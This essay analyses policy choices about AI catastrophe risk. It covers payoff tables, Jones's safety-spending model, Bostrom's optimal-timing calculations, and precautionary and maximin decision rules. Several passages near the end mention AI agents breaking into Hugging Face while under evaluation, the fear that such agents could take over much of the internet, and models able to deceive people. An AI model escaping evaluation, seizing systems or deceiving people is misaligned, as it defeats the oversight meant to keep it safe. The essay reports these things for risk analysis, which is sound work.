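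Forecasters expect more capable AI to be more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. This is only indirect evidence about control, because people could also cause such a catastrophe by misusing AI that works as intended. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt.

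To apply the rule, we need the value of p *without* the measure. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions an estimate of this kind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Most published figures come without a statement of the precautions assumed.

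The value of r can be disappointing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that pragmatic safeguards would make AI's harms less severe. Even with those safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities above 10%. (They were thinking of harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are far short of extinction.)

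### A worked example

The payoffs in this table are illustrative. They are round numbers in arbitrary units, and no data lie behind them.

| Policy | State A: capability levels off | State B: capability rises, control holds | State C: capability rises, control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Staged development | 8 | 80 | −60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero stands for life continuing without more capable AI. Under staged development, companies raise capability in steps and don't take the next step until they have good evidence of control. This gives up a fifth of the benefits, but in state C people usually notice the trouble in time, so the average loss is 60 instead of 1,000.

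Let the chance of state A be 50% and the chance of state C be q, which leaves 50% − q for state B. The expected values are:

- **Full speed:** 0.5 × 10 + (0.5 − q) × 100 − 1,000q = 55 − 1,100q
- **Staged development:** 0.5 × 8 + (0.5 − q) × 80 − 60q = 44 − 140q
- **Halt:** 0

Staging beats full speed when 960q is more than 11, so when q, the chance of state C, is above about 1.1%. A halt beats staging only when q is above about 31%. Since capability keeps rising in half of the cases, a 1.1% chance of state C means that control fails in about 2.3% of the cases where capability keeps rising. So anyone who favors full speed needs to be roughly 98% confident that people would keep control if capability kept rising.

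Between 1.1% and 31%, staging is the best of the three. Irving's 50% and the 5% that Christiano mentioned in Toronto would both justify giving up full speed, but only Irving's figure would justify a halt. (Someone who followed maximin, and looked only at the worst outcome of each policy, would choose the halt whatever the odds.)

### Changing the payoffs

The 98% confidence in control that full speed requires barely depends on how likely capability is to level off. If state A has a 90% chance, staging beats full speed once the chance of state C exceeds 0.4%. Capability then has only a 10% chance of rising, so full speed still requires 96% confidence that AI can be controlled if it does. Someone almost sure that AI will soon hit a limit can still have reason to prefer staging, because it sacrifices very little if they are right.

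The quality of the staging matters more. If staging reduced the loss in state C only to 500, full speed would be best up to 2.1%, staging between 2.1% and 7.6%, and a halt above that. If it reduced the loss only to 900, staging would never be best, and the choice would switch from full speed to a halt at 5%. People who expect developers to ignore bad test results therefore have less reason to favour staging, and could move toward either full speed or a halt.

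The choice also depends on the losses that caution causes. If staging gave up half the benefits instead of a fifth, it would need a 2.8% chance of state C to beat full speed. A halt might have a payoff below zero, for instance because people die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure. If that payoff were −20 in every state, a halt would beat staging only if the chance of state C were above 46%.

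The hardest payoff to choose is the 100 for state B, because it requires judging how good a world of abundance would have to be to justify risking everyone's life. If the benefits of controlled AI were ten times as large under both staging and full speed, full speed would be the best choice until the chance of state C reached almost 9%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much extinction risk an imaginary planner who cares about human welfare would accept for faster growth. The planner can keep today's economy, growing at 1.75% a year, or hand it over to AI that makes it grow by perhaps 30% a year but might kill everyone immediately. The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of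 extinction. If the gains from each doubling shrink moderately, so that total welfare has a ceiling, the limit falls to 0.28%. If they shrink faster still, it is about 0.001%.

All three figures assume that the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. Growiec and Prettner prefer the lower limits because most studies of how individuals save and take risks suggest that the gains shrink quite fast. They also admit that applying such studies to the survival of humanity is untested. The choice between two respectable assumptions changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160, so any one limit depends too heavily on that choice to be treated as a finding.

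### How much is it worth spending?

In October 2026, Gowers wrote that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. A thousandth of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million, so he has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. Cutting a 5% risk by 0.1% of itself would save about 410,000 lives in expectation, which is still a lot for a small institute.

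Gowers was illustrating the stakes and didn't try to estimate what mathematicians can achieve. His calculation also leaves out C, which hardly matters for a few mathematicians' salaries but does matter for a large national program.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), takes the cost of caution into account. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the US produces per person in a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though he doubts that 4% was exactly the right amount.

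In his model, people face a single risk of extinction about ten years from now. They can reduce it by spending part of their income each year until then. If the risk starts at δ (delta), spending x leaves a risk of

δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

where φ (phi) is the share of the risk that money can remove and α (alpha) measures how well the money works. Each dollar removes a little less risk than the one before. People should stop spending when the next dollar would do them more good as ordinary consumption.

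Jones's main example assumes a starting risk of 1%, half of which spending can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If Jones counts one future generation the size of today's population, the recommended spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

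Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

The model also has a break-even point. Jones's approximation is that spending is worthwhile only if

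φ × δ × V × ξ × T > 1

where V is the value of a person's remaining life (about 120 years' worth of consumption), ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years. In the main example this comes to 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If the starting risk were 0.1%, it would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing. The switch comes at a starting risk of about 0.33%.

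The weakest inputs are φ and ξ, because nobody knows how much safety a year's GDP would buy, or whether researchers could make good use of even 1% of it. The 8.1% average reflects the ranges Jones picked, and someone more pessimistic about safety research would get a lower one. He also assumes that AI development goes ahead, so his results support spending money on safety but don't show that slowing down is worthwhile.

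### Pascal's mugging

A well-known weakness of expected value is that a tiny chance of a huge payoff can outweigh a sure loss. In *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed man stops you in the street and asks for your wallet. He promises to come back tomorrow and use magic powers to give a quadrillion people a happy life. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, his offer comes to a thousand happy lives in expectation, which is surely worth more than your wallet. If you object that the chance is smaller, he can promise more. The case is a sharper form of Patrick Lin's worry about tiny probabilities, and critics suspect that arguments about human extinction work the same way.

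The usual reply to the Pascal's mugging objection is that people who work on AI don't think the risk is tiny. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzed the answers of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5%, which is high enough to take seriously, and the mean was 16.2%.

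These estimates are rough, though. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a self-selected audience at Harvard averaged 50.5% on a similar question, so the results depend heavily on who responds. Kauk also asked 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, but he thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including these same surveys.

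Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) responded in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures have no data behind them and make a wild claim sound scientific. She is right that nobody measured this probability, but the lack of data makes it hard to know and doesn't show that it is small.

So we can test the reply on the people who worry least. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, skeptical participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while concerned experts put it at 20%. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting nearer events. Growiec and Prettner list a superforecaster estimate of 0.38% and an estimate of under 0.01% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI.

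A chance of 0.12% is about one in 800. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be about ten million deaths, and governments regularly act on much smaller dangers. Both this chance and LeCun's ceiling of one in 10,000 are far higher than the mugger's one in a trillion, though LeCun's "under 0.01%" could also mean something far below that ceiling.

But the skeptics can accept the whole expected-value argument and still reject expensive precautions, because a risk too large to dismiss can be too small to justify a particular measure. At 0.12% or 0.38%, full speed has a higher expected value than staging in the table above. If the losses in state C were ten times as large under both policies, staging would break even at almost exactly the skeptics' 0.12%. In Jones's main example, 0.12% is too low to justify any spending, and 0.38% is barely high enough. Both estimates also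 cover the rest of the century, while the risk in his example arrives within about a decade.

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk may be too low. It comes from a tournament whose results were published in 2023, before most of the progress that has since alarmed people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's overall impact by about twice as much as experts did. This suggests they had underestimated the technology, though those expectations weren't estimates of extinction risk.

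Low estimates can also depend on the precautions under debate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of major risks, some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules. If governments cited those estimates as a reason not to make such rules, the estimates would no longer apply.

Pascal's mugging can recur when r is tiny. A large government program might plausibly cut a 2% risk in half. One person's donation might cut it by a billionth of a percentage point, if it does anything at all, and the case for donating then depends on multiplying a huge loss by a number that nobody can check. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, defends cost-benefit analysis for extreme risks but warns officials not to rely on the numbers alone in cases like this.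 He wants them to also explain in words why a policy should work.

Expected value can also favour recklessness when the stakes are enormous. When Growiec and Prettner assume that extra wealth loses value unusually slowly as people get richer, the good future becomes infinitely valuable at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. Their planner then builds the AI even at a 99% risk of killing everyone. Anyone who finds that absurd should be equally suspicious of a case for caution that depends on counting trillions of future people. Jones's case doesn't depend on them, since he counts only people who are already alive.

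## What does delay cost, and how long a delay is worth it?

The payoff table gave a halt a value of zero, which leaves out the people who would die during it. About 170,000 people die each day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Even people who want AI to slow down can feel this loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later (Amodei, 2026).

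In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how long a delay is worth it. He finds that, under many assumptions, people alive today would do better to accept a high risk of extinction than to wait long. This shocked some of his admirers because he has written about the risk of human extinction since the early 2000s.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

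Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, or it might give them many more years in better health. Without it, the danger on any one day is small but adds up over time. The patient could wait for a more skillful surgeon, but might die before the operation. Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play is safe.

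The calculation counts only people alive now, a perspective philosophers call *person-affecting*. It treats extinction as bad because those people would die, and gives no weight to the loss of later generations. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence immediately or never. Global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. If superintelligence ended aging, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, roughly 0.07% a year, and could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

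(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on how many years of life success would add. If success added only 20, the limit would fall to 33%. It also depends on who benefits. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. The average gain would then be about four hours per person, too little to justify much risk to everyone's life.

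### When to stop waiting

Few advocates of delay want to wait forever, so Bostrom also asks when to launch. Suppose superintelligence is ready and safety research is gradually reducing the risk of launching it. Let p be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, m₀ the yearly chance that a person dies of something else, and V that person's life expectancy after a successful launch.

If people wait another year, each of them has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch. Anyone who does loses a (1 − p) chance of living V more years, so the expected cost is m₀ × (1 − p) × V years of life. In return, if the year's research lowers the risk by Δp, everyone gains Δp × V years in expectation. They also get about one extra year of ordinary life before the launch, whether or not it succeeds. So waiting pays while

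Δp × V + 1 > m₀ × (1 − p) × V

or, after dividing by V,

Δp > m₀ × (1 − p) − 1/V

This gives the same stopping point as the formula in Bostrom's appendix. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because a constant death rate at that level gives a life expectancy of 40 years. With p at 20% and V at 1,400, the right-hand side is 2% minus 0.07%, or about 1.9 percentage points. Another year of delay is worth it if research would cut the risk from 20% to 18%, but not if the risk would fall only to 18.5%.

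The required improvement is smaller when the launch is more dangerous. At a risk of 80%, it is only about 0.4 points, because the launch would probably have killed the people who die while waiting for it.

The table shows some of the best waiting times in the model. Safety progress of 10% a year means that each year of research removes a tenth of the risk that is left. (A LessWrong commenter who rebuilt the model found a mistake in one entry, which the table corrects.)

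| Safety progress | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 95% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% a year | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
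| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits are in the middle rows, where research helps moderately. People gain little by waiting when research hardly helps, and they don't need to wait long when it quickly lowers the risk. If research makes no progress, people should never launch at a 99% risk, because that is above the 97% limit.

With safety progress of 10% a year, people launch when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 18.6%, whether it started at 20%, 50%, 80% or 95%. Those who start at a higher risk wait longer to reach that level, but don't end up any safer at launch.

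### A plain count of deaths

Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion. The rates differ because everyone in Bostrom's model has the same chance of dying each year, while in reality most people die old and much of the world is young. In the model, 22% of the people alive today die within ten years. At current rates, it would be closer to 8%.

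This makes short delays much easier to justify. With an annual death rate of 0.76%, a one-year wait at 20% risk is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, instead of 1.9. If the death rate stayed at that level, the best wait would be about 11 years, instead of the eight months in the table. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhere between the two. Most of the practical debate is about delays of a few years, for which the real death rate is the better guide.

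Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by at least 0.76 points, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death that year. It almost certainly wouldn't have, since new treatments need trials and take years to reach most of the world.

### Discounting and quality of life

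The calculation so far gives a year of life in the 30th century the same weight as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year. At today's value, the 1,400 years of life expected if superintelligence succeeds are then worth about 33 years, and the ordinary 40 years without it are worth about 18. This cuts the advantage of success from 35 times as much life to less than twice as much. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to about 44%.

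Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which favors an earlier launch. On the other hand, most people wouldn't stake their life on a coin flip to double the years they have left, so Bostrom makes each additional year worth a little less than the one before. The next table shows the best waiting times when safety improves by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
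|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | Launch now | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, people should wait to launch whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if the future they hope to reach is infinitely good. Waiting raises their chance of reaching it.

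The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. Bostrom adds that a government giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner.

### What the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the people who most influenced his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says the prospect of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. His first complaint is that Bostrom ignores future generations, who were central to much of his earlier work.

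Even a little concern for future people changes the results a lot. One LessWrong commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from almost 19% to about 6%. The longer wait looks worthwhile, and the result suggests that the short waits depend on giving future people no weight.

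Bostrom replied in the discussion that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a reasonable moral outlook and wanted to see what follows from it alone. He also argued that governments mostly act for their current citizens and spend far more on them than on distant generations. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile. I find the critic more convincing, because people can have only a modest concern for the future and still care a great deal whether humanity survives.

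Another commenter used the 97% limit to argue that average life expectancy can hide important differences, comparing a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people. If survivors get 1,400 years either way, life expectancy is the same. The commenter argued that anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer the second, because the survivors could have children, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when life expectancy rises and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to advance is not.

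People also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to do well and the world to go on, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Häggström suspects that an ordinary person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom thinks concern for children favors a later launch and concern for aging parents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that their wish for the world to survive belongs in an analysis of extinction risk that he has put off and may never write.

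The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a failed launch would also kill the young, the healthy and everyone who had objected. Häggström would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. When a LessWrong commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a doctor can explain the odds to a patient without taking over the decision, and that his analysis could likewise inform whoever decides. That is a fair defense of doing the analysis, but it leaves open whether a company may act on it without asking anyone.

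Finally, people might live longer without superintelligence. A commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough against aging by other means. Bostrom does examine a case where superintelligence is ready to launch at a 50% risk and such a breakthrough then cuts death rates to the level he expects from successful superintelligence. With 3% discounting, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, and with 1.5% discounting it is almost 15 years. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that progress has been slow.

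Delaying superintelligence also doesn't have to delay all medical AI. During a pause, researchers could keep using existing systems, as well as systems built for biology that are weaker than superintelligence. The only deaths that count against delay are those that superintelligence would prevent and weaker AI would not, which may be far fewer than 170,000 a day.

### If future people count

For someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity, individual deaths during the wait hardly affect the best launch date. The danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If h is the yearly chance of that, the extra year pays while

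Δp > h × (1 − p)

With an illustrative h of 0.1% and a 20% risk from AI, another year of delay is worth it if it cuts that risk by at least 0.08 percentage points. If safety progress cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is just under 1%.

If h is much higher, there is less reason to wait. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce other dangers, including those from synthetic biology, so delaying it could leave people exposed to them for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with all other dangers combined, and to raise it otherwise. At an h of 2.5%, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about five months, even less than in Bostrom's model.

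Before calculating how much to spend on AI safety, the economist Charles Jones studied a different tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes the paper, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner has to choose how long to keep it running. As in Growiec and Prettner's model, the answer depends very strongly on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

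A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. The planner should switch AI off once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing the year of life then outweighs a 10% gain in consumption.

- **If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare**, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction.
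- **If each doubling adds half as much as the last**, the planner stops after about four and a half years, at a 4.4% chance of extinction.

The planner accepts much more danger if AI also lowers ordinary death rates, because rich people gain little from more consumption but still want more time to enjoy what they have. Such high risks are acceptable in Bostrom's tables for the same reason, since the benefit there is mostly extra life. The case for speed is much weaker if faster growth is the only benefit.

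### When a pause buys most

In the tables above, safety research advances at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would go faster once researchers had the finished system, because they could test it directly and get its help. So he divides the work into stages. Before the system exists, research might remove 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once it exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, drops to 25% a year for the next year, and then drops further.

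With these rates, a pause covering the two fast stages lasts 1.3 years and removes 48% of the risk. A pause of the same length before the system existed would remove about 6%. Bostrom therefore favors moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing briefly before its full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk. The best plan, if it were possible, would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

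But he chose the stages himself, without any data on how fast such research would go. Many of the best pauses in this part of the paper last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because that is when the fast stages end. If the fast progress lasted five years, the best pauses could be much longer.

Bostrom also considers a case where developers run safety tests during the pause and launch when the results look good enough. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk slightly. In both scenarios people do better than with a fixed launch date, provided developers would hold back a system that failed the tests.

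A badly timed pause could also do harm. If governments stopped development too early and the pause seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse to stop again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom stresses that, for reasons like these, his calculations alone don't support any particular policy.

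Amodei agrees that a pause can come too early. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

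Amodei has an interest in this account, since Anthropic grew into one of the largest AI companies during the years when he thinks a pause would have been pointless. But his main point is plausible, because researchers in 2023 had no agents like those that attacked Hugging Face to study. They could still have used the time for theory, which depends less on capable models. Amodei also wants more time now so that the public can debate how AI should be used, and that debate could have started in 2023.

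If he is right about the next year or two, a delay easily passes Bostrom's test. At a 20% risk, a one-year delay would have to remove about a tenth of the danger to pass using Bostrom's death rate, or about a thirty-seventh using the actual rate, and both are too small to count as *greatly* reducing it.

Amodei and Bostrom differ about when to slow down. Bostrom places the pause after superintelligence is technically ready, and his model assumes that nothing can go badly wrong before launch. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while they were still being evaluated. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. If a system can escape while its developers are testing it, they need to slow down before they build it.

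## What if nobody can give reliable probabilities?

Bostrom's waiting times depend on the chance that a launch kills everyone, and the payoff table depends on the chance of state C. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ so much that they could support any of the table's three policies, so people who disagree about the policy can disagree about the number instead. Some philosophers and economists doubt that any single number can represent what people know about this risk.

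### Chances that nobody can measure

The distinction between risk and deep uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight. John Maynard Keynes thought nobody could calculate the chance of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years. "We simply do not know," he wrote. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that the same may be true of AI. He asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and although people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can name a figure, Sunstein doesn't see what they could base it on.

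Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that people's choices can always be read as if they had assigned a probability to every event. A government that lets AI development continue, for instance, acts as if the danger were fairly small. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers. Those probabilities wouldn't necessarily be a good guide to the actual danger.

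Another way to get probabilities is to treat every state as equally likely. Each of the three states in the payoff table then has a one-third chance, and staging comes out best, with an expected value of about 9, against 0 for a halt. But someone could just as reasonably divide state C into a sudden loss of control and a gradual one. With four equally likely states, two of them bad, the expected value of staging falls to −8 and the halt comes out best, even though neither the situation nor the evidence has changed.

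Total ignorance is rare, though, and Sunstein thinks regulators can usually give at least a range. Sometimes a range is enough. If everyone agreed that the chance of state C was between 2% and 20%, staging would have the highest expected value across that whole range. The choice is harder when the range crosses a break-even point. The published estimates for AI cross both of the break-even points in the table, 1.1% and 31%.

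### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The best-known principle for acting without reliable odds is the precautionary principle, which has many versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two influential ones:

- **The weak form** comes from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992. A lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
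- **The strong form** puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, who has to show that it is safe. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote a version of it at the Wingspread conference in 1998.

The debate about AI suggests that not everybody accepts the weak form, although Sunstein has called it trivial on the ground that everybody does. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes a complaint by the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that a proposed Californian safety law would make developers "engage in speculative fiction". It also cites the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone rules against existential risk until regulators know more. Under the weak form, that lack of knowledge is not a reason to wait. Critics can still argue that a particular measure costs too much, because the weak form covers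 only cost-effective measures.

Supporters of the strong form usually mean that safety must be proven to some agreed standard. Critics often read it as demanding absolute proof, which no technology could provide. For AI, the policy's effect depends almost entirely on the standard chosen. Staged development already puts the burden of proof on companies, because they need good evidence of control before each step. If governments demanded evidence that nobody knows how to produce, the same policy would halt development.

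### Three rules that need no single probability

Neither form of the principle ranks the policies in the payoff table. Decision theorists have proposed rules that do, and three of these rules give different answers.

*Maximin* ranks policies only by their worst outcomes, so it selects the halt. It would still do so if staging were worth a million in state B and lost only 1 in state C. Ignoring all other outcomes makes maximin a poor general rule. Given a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5, it selects the first because 6 is slightly better than 5.

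An article in Lawfare nevertheless calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a maximin strategy, and uses maximin to argue that regulation is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. But applying maximin to the payoff table means stopping development altogether, which goes well beyond regulation.

*Minimax regret* gives some weight to lost benefits. A policy's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff any policy would have achieved in that state. The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

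| Policy | Regret in state A | Regret in state B | Regret in state C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged development | 2 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Halt | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Staging has the smallest maximum regret, because a halt in state B would forgo all the benefits of AI that people could have controlled. This result is fairly robust, since full speed would have the smallest only if the payoffs in state B were more than fifty times as large under both staging and full speed.

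But adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which option wins under minimax regret. Suppose governments also consider a single, tightly guarded international project. Its payoff is −50 in states A and B, where it wastes money and effort, and 50 in state C, where it keeps control after companies would have lost it. The best payoff in state C is now 50, so the largest regret of staging rises to 110. The project's own largest regret is 150, and a halt's is still 100, so the halt now wins. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) describes perhaps the most central requirement for consistent choice, which is that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options are removed. Minimax regret breaks this requirement here, because the halt is acceptable only while the project is on the list.

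*Maximin expected utility* is a compromise between maximin and ordinary expected value. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it its standard form in 1989. People start with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. They calculate each policy's lowest expected value within that range and choose the policy for which this value is highest.

Suppose the chance of state A is still 50% and the chance of state C is between 1% and 20%. At 20%, full speed is worth −165, staging 16 and a halt 0, so staging is best under the rule. If the chance of state C might be as high as 40%, the value of staging falls to −12 and the halt is best.

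Only the top of the range matters in this example. A range from 1% to 40% leads to the same choice as a range from 39% to 40%, though the second describes a much more dangerous world. So a single alarmed expert could change the policy by giving a higher estimate. People could leave out estimates they consider unreasonable, but they would then be judging likelihoods, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

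Uncertainty about the capability limit makes the rule even more cautious. If people can't estimate the chance of state A either, the least favorable assumption for staging is that state B has no chance, because most of the benefits come in state B. Staging then beats a halt only if the chance of state C is certain to be below about 12%, instead of 31%. The possibility that AI levels off harmlessly strengthens the case for a halt because the rule compares a halt with staging in a world where staging has little to gain.

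Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. People may dislike not knowing the odds, and so decide as if the odds were unfavorable. Or they may give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds exactly. Maximin expected utility reflects only the first attitude. If everyone agreed on a 20% chance of state C, the rule would give the same answer as ordinary expected value.

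In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read reaches a similar conclusion without formulas. He argues that people should take stronger precautions against a danger they can't calculate, because they don't know how bad it could get. When climate models are unreliable, for example, warming could be worse than expected as well as milder. He applies this to cases where the possible gain is fairly small and the possible loss has no clear limit. The possible loss from AI has no clear limit either, but it is much less clear that the possible gain is small.

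### Do people care enough about the gains?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to specify when maximin is reasonable. He uses the example of a choice between two offers. One ends with either $100 or being shot, and the other with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second offer looks much more sensible, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

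Gardiner takes three conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin assures them.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have outcomes that people cannot accept.

He adds that the threat has to be realistic. According to Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this.

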